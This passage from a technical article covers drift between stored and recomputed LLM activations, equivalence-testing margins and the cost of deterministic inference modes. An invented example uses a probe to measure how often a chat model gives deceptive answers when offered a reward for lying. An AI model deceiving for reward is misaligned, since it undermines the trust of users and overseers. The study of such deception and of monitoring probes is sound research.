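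The effect on Khatri's fp32 result is larger. No changes in 201,960 verdicts would give an upper limit of 0.002% on the rate of change. Counting only the 1,870 texts behind those verdicts raises the limit about a hundredfold, to 0.2%. The higher figure is safer to quote for new texts.

A simple remedy is to count each text once, as changed if any probe's label changed. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) does something similar. It has 500 pairs of runs but only 100 tasks, so it reports how many tasks gained and how many lost alongside McNemar's test. Another remedy is to compute one figure per problem and run the test on those figures. For Matteson's main comparison, this reduced the test statistic from 8.61 to 5.51, which is still strong evidence.

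Repeating a run does not create independent trials either. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested equivalence on three runs with greedy decoding, and acknowledges that they differed only through leftover numerical variation. It suggests that a paired test on the 5,000 individual questions would have been stronger without requiring more runs.

### An invented case

Suppose a team has saved activations for 10,000 answers from a chat model. Half the prompts offered the model a reward for lying. A probe labels 40% of the answers to those prompts deceptive, against 20% of the rest, and the team claims that the reward makes deception much more common. These numbers are invented.

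The team first works out how much the labels could change without affecting the claim. If 2% of all labels changed and every change narrowed the gap, the gap would shrink by 4 points, from 20 to 16. The paper's claim would be the same with a 16-point gap, so the team sets the margin at 2% of labels. The share of changed labels cannot be negative, so the team needs only the one-sided test for the upper limit, not both one-sided tests. The team uses the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, which is slightly stricter than a 5% one-sided test.

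It then draws 500 answers at random, recomputes their activations from the saved token ids and applies the unchanged probe. Three labels (0.6%) change. The upper limit is 1.75%, below the margin, so the claim passes.

A second team with the same margin checks only 100 answers and finds no changes. Its observed rate is lower than the first team's, but its upper limit is 3.7%, so its check does not pass. The activations may be adequate, but the sample is too small to show it. With no changes, the team would need at least 189 answers to bring the upper limit below 2%.

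Now suppose the first team's model runs on a shared server that sets its own batch sizes, so two fresh runs can also differ. The team makes a second fresh run, and 2 of the 500 labels differ between the fresh runs, which is the replica floor. The 3 changes still pass the 2% test, but they no longer suggest a problem with the stored file, because two fresh runs disagree almost as often. The excess is 1 label in 500, or 0.2 points. If the 3 changes and the 2 differences affect different answers, a rough 95% interval for the excess is −0.7 to +1.1 points.

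If the floor had been zero, the same 3 changes would have pointed to a repeatable difference between the original run and the fresh ones. The claim would still have passed, but the team would have had a reason to look for the cause.

A large change matters even when the floor is high. Suppose the stored and fresh labels differed on 30 of 500 answers and the two fresh runs differed on 29. The stored file would be hardly worse than a fresh one, but the 6% rate of change would still exceed the margin. The excess over the floor shows whether storage caused the change, but the stability of the conclusion depends on the total change.

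### Benign, consequential or invalid

Khatri's three classes, introduced at the start, give an order for the checks. Validity comes first, because an invalid result can pass every later test. If a probe receives undefined values, its check for "above zero" is false for every text in both runs. The labels then agree perfectly, with 0 changes in 500 and a reassuring upper limit of 0.8% on the rate of change. Khatri advises detecting such cases and refusing to use them.

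The next step is to check whether the difference is behaviourally consequential, meaning that it has changed a discrete choice such as the next token. If it has, researchers need to measure how often labels change under the settings the model will actually run with. A perturbation that changes no decision is benign, and Khatri suggests ignoring it.

The invented case falls between these two definitions, since 3 labels changed but the text did not. Such a difference can reasonably be called benign for a stated conclusion if the upper limit is within the margin. The 3 changes are benign for the claim about the 20-point gap, but they would be consequential for a case study of one of the answers whose label changed. The second team's result fits none of the classes, because 0 changes in 100 leaves the matter undecided.

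### Is any margin arbitrary?

A sceptic can object that the team could just as easily have chosen 1% or 3%, and that its check would have failed at 1%. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, point out that a test has little chance of succeeding if the margin is too small, and that success is meaningless if the margin is too large. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis can use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. This approach openly acknowledges limited resources, but it gives smaller samples wider margins, so it is a poor basis for declaring drift harmless.

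It is better to derive the margin from the claim. Tomek and colleagues describe a drug that halves the force of a muscle. If a change in acidity were the cause, pH should have changed by about 0.3 units, so showing that the change lies within ±0.1 counts against that explanation. They accept that researchers may choose different margins but say this "subjectivity is not a flaw", because a stated and justified margin is open to criticism. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) takes the same approach. It reports gaps of 30 to 48 points between two groups of models and treats a difference of 5 points within one of those groups as negligible. It also gives results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see whether the choice matters.

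The 5-point margin in *The Deterministic Horizon*, for example, did not meet this requirement, because it was as large as the smallest effect that a rival explanation predicted. The paper acknowledges that the test could therefore be passed even if there were an effect of about that size, and it relies more on another result, a difference of 0.9 points.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively and should instead report the bound that the data support. They also derive a curve of bounds, one for each error rate, which remains valid even if a reader picks a margin after seeing the results.

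For stored activations, the two answers work well together. A paper can report both a 2% margin fixed in advance and the upper limit of 1.75%. A reader who would tolerate only 1% can then see that the check is insufficient for their purpose. Reporting the upper limit does not remove the need for a margin, because someone still has to decide whether 1.75% is small enough for the claim.

### Two caveats for a paper

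A useful caveat should include the configuration, metric, replica floor, endpoint and bound, and should not go beyond what the test showed. "Stored and recomputed activations differ slightly" is too vague for a reader to assess. Varshney recommends writing "no detected movement" rather than "preservation" unless the researcher has run an equivalence test against a margin set in advance.

For the first team's harmless difference, the caveat could read:

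> We analysed activations saved from layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, run in bf16 on a shared H100 server with variable batch sizes. For a random sample of 500 answers, we recomputed the activations from the same token ids on the same server. The median relative error was 1.2%, compared with 1.1% between two fresh runs. The probe's label changed for 3 answers (0.6%, 95% Wilson interval 0.2% to 1.75%), compared with 2 between the fresh runs. This is within the 2% margin we set in advance. Even if 2% of labels changed, the reported 20-point gap would still be at least 16 points. Labels may change for answers close to the threshold.

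Now suppose another team generated its answers anew at a different batch size. Its caveat, also invented, reports a consequential difference:

> We saved activations while Llama-3.1-8B generated answers in bf16 with greedy decoding, at batch size 4 on one L4 GPU. We then generated 500 of the answers again at batch size 16. By the 20th token, 120 texts had diverged. Where the tokens still matched, the median relative error was 1.3%. Two repeats at batch size 16 were identical, so the replica floor was zero. The probe's label at the 20th token changed for 21 answers (4.2%, 95% Wilson interval 2.8% to 6.3%), which exceeds our margin of 2%. Our results therefore describe only the saved texts, not how the model would answer the same prompts at another batch size.

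## Preventing the drift and what that costs

A team that has not yet run its model can avoid much of this testing. The simplest precautions only make drift easier to trace, and eliminating it often means running the model more slowly.

### Records, file formats and unmixed data

Saving the token ids, logits, a checksum and the full configuration with the activations helps a later user find out what changed, though it does not prevent drift. Lorup's record of the re-feeding experiment is a good template. It gives checksums for the weights, configuration file and tokenizer, and lists the GPU, driver, software versions, attention backend, TF32 settings and batch size.

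A SHA-256 checksum takes 32 bytes regardless of the file's size, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. Lorup had discarded the original KV caches without keeping a checksum. When Lorup later compared the two experiments, 1,158 summary figures per cache comparison matched for all 200 texts, but this could not prove that the caches were identical. Checksums would have shown whether they were, but they can't show the size of a difference, so the saved logits are still needed to judge that.

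A bf16 file stores raw bf16 activations exactly and is half the size of an fp32 file, which can't restore digits already lost in the bf16 computation. Saving in fp32 avoids further rounding if the model computed in fp32, or if a script averaged or centred the activations before saving them.

A study can avoid drift between stored and fresh activations by using only stored ones, or only fresh ones from a single configuration. For example, this drift doesn't affect a probe trained and tested on the same stored file. That doesn't help if the probe will later monitor a running model, so in that case its training activations should come from the configuration that will serve users.

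### Keeping the batch the same

On a private machine, running the same texts with the same batch size and padding usually gives bit-identical results with almost no overhead. On a server, SGLang's documentation suggests turning off prompt caching and sending one request at a time, which makes results "mostly deterministic".

Sending requests one at a time leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B took 12.3 seconds to answer a batch of 8 mathematics prompts and 16.9 seconds to answer a batch of 64. Running the 64 prompts as eight batches of 8 would take about 98 seconds, nearly six times as long, and running them one at a time would take even longer.

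### Kernels that always add in the same order

Thinking Machines explains how to make kernels batch-invariant for the three operations in a forward pass that involve long sums.

For normalisation, one core computes each token's whole sum, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. Small batches finish quickly, so the slowdown is tolerable.

For matrix multiplication, the software uses one kernel configuration for every batch size and never splits a sum between cores (split-K). Horace He's kernel, built this way, ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger gap on an H100, where He's kernel reached at most 194 trillion operations per second and cuBLAS reached 527. They attribute the gap to the lack of split-K and to newer hardware features that only cuBLAS uses.

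Attention needs two changes. The software writes the new keys and values into the cache before the kernel runs, so the kernel always reads one continuous list, however many tokens were already cached. It also cuts that list into pieces of a fixed size. For example, it might always cut 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of how many cores are free.

In Horace He's Feynman test, batch-invariant kernels reduced the 80 versions of the answer to one. But generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with Qwen3-8B took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, compared with 26 seconds in standard vLLM. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than with standard vLLM. He also notes that another GPU or PyTorch version may give different numbers, so the kernels guarantee identical results only on a fixed setup.

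### The deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM

SGLang and vLLM now offer such kernels as a built-in option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that 256 requests to Qwen3-8B on an H200 took 24 to 55% longer with SGLang's deterministic mode on. The slowdown averaged 34% for two of the three attention backends. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

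Other measurements vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found that SGLang's batch-invariant kernels added 10 to 33% to the running time on four H20 GPUs. In Chu and colleagues' tests on an older A6000, the kernels typically more than doubled it. The delay also grows with load. When Gond and colleagues sent 18 requests per second to an SGLang server, the median response time was 2.8 seconds in normal mode and 10.6 seconds in deterministic mode.

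According to *Deterministic Inference*, SGLang's deterministic mode now works with six attention backends, four of which can also reuse cached prompts. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta feature and warns of a possible slowdown without giving a figure. vLLM's mode runs on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The tested models include the Llama 3.1 series and several mixture-of-experts models. For one model with sliding-window attention, the developers skip the test that compares decode with prefill, which is the comparison that matters most for re-feeding.

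vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), the developers' task list, includes a request for help making the batch-invariant mode faster. It also lists desirable additions, including support for reusing cached prompts and for speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens and then checks them together.

### Why the mode needs a test

The small experiments with vLLM's mode by Matteson and Lorup, mentioned in the section on resuming generation, had different outcomes.

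| | Matteson | Lorup |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM version | 0.22.1 | 0.24.0 |
| GPU | A100 | B200 |
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Runs compared | Resumed from the cache or re-fed | Prompt alone or in a pair |
| Sample | 395 tokens from 10 problems | 10 prompts |
| Agreement | Every credit estimate, probe text and log-probability | Same tokens on 7 prompts |

Lorup confirmed that the mode was on, and repeated pairs matched exactly on all ten prompts. The results were therefore repeatable at a fixed batch size, but they still depended on the batch size, which the mode is meant to prevent. vLLM's developers list both models as tested.

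Nobody has traced the cause. The version, GPU, model and type of comparison all differed, so both results can be correct. The current vLLM page also describes special handling of matrix multiplication on newer GPU generations, including the B200 but not the A100, so the two experiments may have used different kernels.

Others have had similar trouble. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant under vLLM's initial implementation. They had not tested Qwen3-8B, the model for which the developers had reported success. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, monishver11 describes an automated vLLM test that fails intermittently on L4 GPUs with the mode on but passes on other hardware.

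Anyone who relies on the mode should therefore test it on their own model, GPU and software version. LMSYS's test suite is a good template. It runs a prompt at different batch sizes, mixes short and long prompts, and batches prompts that share the same beginning. The last test was the most revealing, with standard kernels producing up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials and deterministic mode producing one.

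A test for stored activations should compare the activations themselves bit for bit, because matching text is weaker evidence. In Lorup's check, the tokens matched on seven prompts, but the log-probabilities matched on only six.

### Checking tokens instead of replacing kernels

A batch-invariant mode slows every request in a batch, even if only one user needs a reproducible answer. In an example from Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required determinism, SGLang had to use the slower kernels for all of them, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. The researchers' own system, LLM-42, produced 911 in the same case.

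LLM-42 generates tokens with the usual fast kernels and then checks them:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing in other requests, so the first token is reproducible.
2. It generates the next few tokens in an ordinary batch, whatever its size.
3. It processes those tokens again in one call of a fixed size, adding dummy tokens if necessary. Because the size never changes, the kernels add in the same order every time.
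4. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the checked token at that point, and continues from there. The keys and values from the check replace those in the cache.

Checking many tokens at once is more efficient per token, but the server must recompute more of them when a check finds a disagreement. It recomputed about 7% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together. Even when every request needed determinism, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

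Chu and colleagues propose MarginGate, which checks a token only if the gap between the top two logits is below a threshold. They found that changing the batch size altered 0.3 to 1.3% of tokens, counting only those before the texts had diverged. With a threshold of 4, MarginGate checked 19% of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens and reproduced every text in the calibration set. But they chose that threshold because it reproduced those texts, and for other datasets they report only the overhead, so the threshold could miss a change in a different kind of text.

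MarginGate makes the text reproducible but not the activations, because the ordinary bf16 values still drift wherever it skips the check. Chu and colleagues found that this drift in the cached keys and values stayed roughly constant until the first changed token, so it is harmless for reproducing the text, but it would still be present in a probe's input. With LLM-42, a researcher can avoid the problem by saving activations from the checking pass instead of the fast one.

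### The same sum on one, two or eight GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels do not give matching results when the number of GPUs sharing each layer changes. Zhang and colleagues solve this by arranging every sum as a fixed tree. With eight partial sums, the order is always

((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8)).

One GPU can do all the additions. Two GPUs can each add one half, and four can each add one pair, then combine their results in the same order. The number of GPUs affects only where each addition takes place.

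The experiment ran Qwen3-8B on the AIME'24 problems with fixed random seeds in 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size. Standard kernels gave an average of 12 different answers per problem, and batch-invariant kernels gave 7.9. Adding the tree reduced the average to one. With both methods, runs took 22 to 63% longer than normal operation.

### LayerCast: smaller errors instead of a fixed order

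Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast makes the rounding errors much smaller without changing the order of addition. It stores the weights in bf16, converts each layer's weights to fp32 just before use, and does all the arithmetic in fp32. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than running the model entirely in fp32.

LayerCast makes results nearly, but not exactly, reproducible. When Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and the number of GPUs, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to MATH500 diverged in bf16, compared with fewer than 3.4% with LayerCast.

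Chu and colleagues timed LayerCast, LLM-42 and MarginGate on one A6000 with a batch size of 8. The table shows how much longer each took than ordinary bf16.

| Model | LayerCast | LLM-42 | MarginGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 133% | 70% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 354% | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 347% | 51% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 374% | 48% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 345% | 72% | 85% |

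LayerCast made the larger models more than four times slower. MarginGate saved a lot of time on three models but almost none on Qwen2.5-7B. It was slower than LLM-42 on the reasoning model, where near-ties are so common that it had to check half of all tokens. The prototype restarts generation after each correction, so a version built into the server should be somewhat faster.

Despite its overhead, LayerCast can be useful for a small sample because higher precision reduces drift from almost every source, including a change of GPU. But it produces fp32 activations, which will differ from those of a deployed bf16 model by the usual rounding error of about 1%.

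### Does determinism hide useful variation?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that exact repeatability is the wrong goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides the rest. The paper reports that evaluations with one deterministic answer per prompt underestimate both what models can do and how easily they fail. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning also lose their benefit if every line is the same.

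Their most pressing argument is about safety. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt 1% of the time under random sampling, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including that answer at least once. Greedy decoding may never produce it, however often a tester repeats the prompt.

This is a good argument for sampling, but not for leaving the arithmetic uncontrolled. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and the evidence they describe concerns sampling. Rounding noise is a poor substitute. It mostly swaps tokens that are nearly tied, so it would rarely reveal the 1% answer, and how often it swaps them depends on the server's load instead of the model's probabilities.

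Deterministic computation still allows varied sampling. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the sampler uses a seed to compute a random number for each possible token, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with its intended probability. A tester can use 100 seeds to get 100 varied answers, then reproduce a dangerous one exactly. The tester has to set a different seed for each request, because SGLang uses 42 by default.

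Joshi and colleagues accept that bitwise determinism is "extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing, and certain scientific audits", but they still object that a repeatable result may depend on one particular order of addition. If a patching effect appears at batch size 8 and vanishes at batch size 16, repeating the experiment a thousand times at batch size 8 won't reveal the problem.

### When a few replicas are better value

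Replicas (repeated runs under ordinary conditions) can reveal such fragility, especially if they vary the batch size. They also often take less time than a deterministic mode. For 10,000 texts, a deterministic mode that adds 34% to the running time adds as much time as processing 3,400 more texts. Two fresh runs of a random sample of 500 take as much time as processing 1,000 texts, and they measure both the drift and the replica floor. Matteson's entire study, with repeated passes on three models, cost less than $10 in rented GPU time.

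Replicas are usually the better choice for averages, such as a probe's accuracy or a benchmark score, because most of the changes cancel out. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs with random sampling, reported with error bars, if there is enough computing time, and fp32 if there is only enough for one greedy run.

Replicas are also the only option for a file that already exists. Turning on a deterministic mode now makes future runs match each other, but it doesn't make them match activations saved earlier with standard kernels. Changing the GPU or software version later can also make new runs differ from earlier deterministic ones.

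Determinism is worthwhile when the result is a single case or a selection of tokens, since averaging can't protect either from drift. It also helps with debugging, because any remaining difference must come from something other than the batch. Matteson recommends deterministic kernels for studies of individual tokens, but advises reporting a replica floor in every case, which takes only one extra run.
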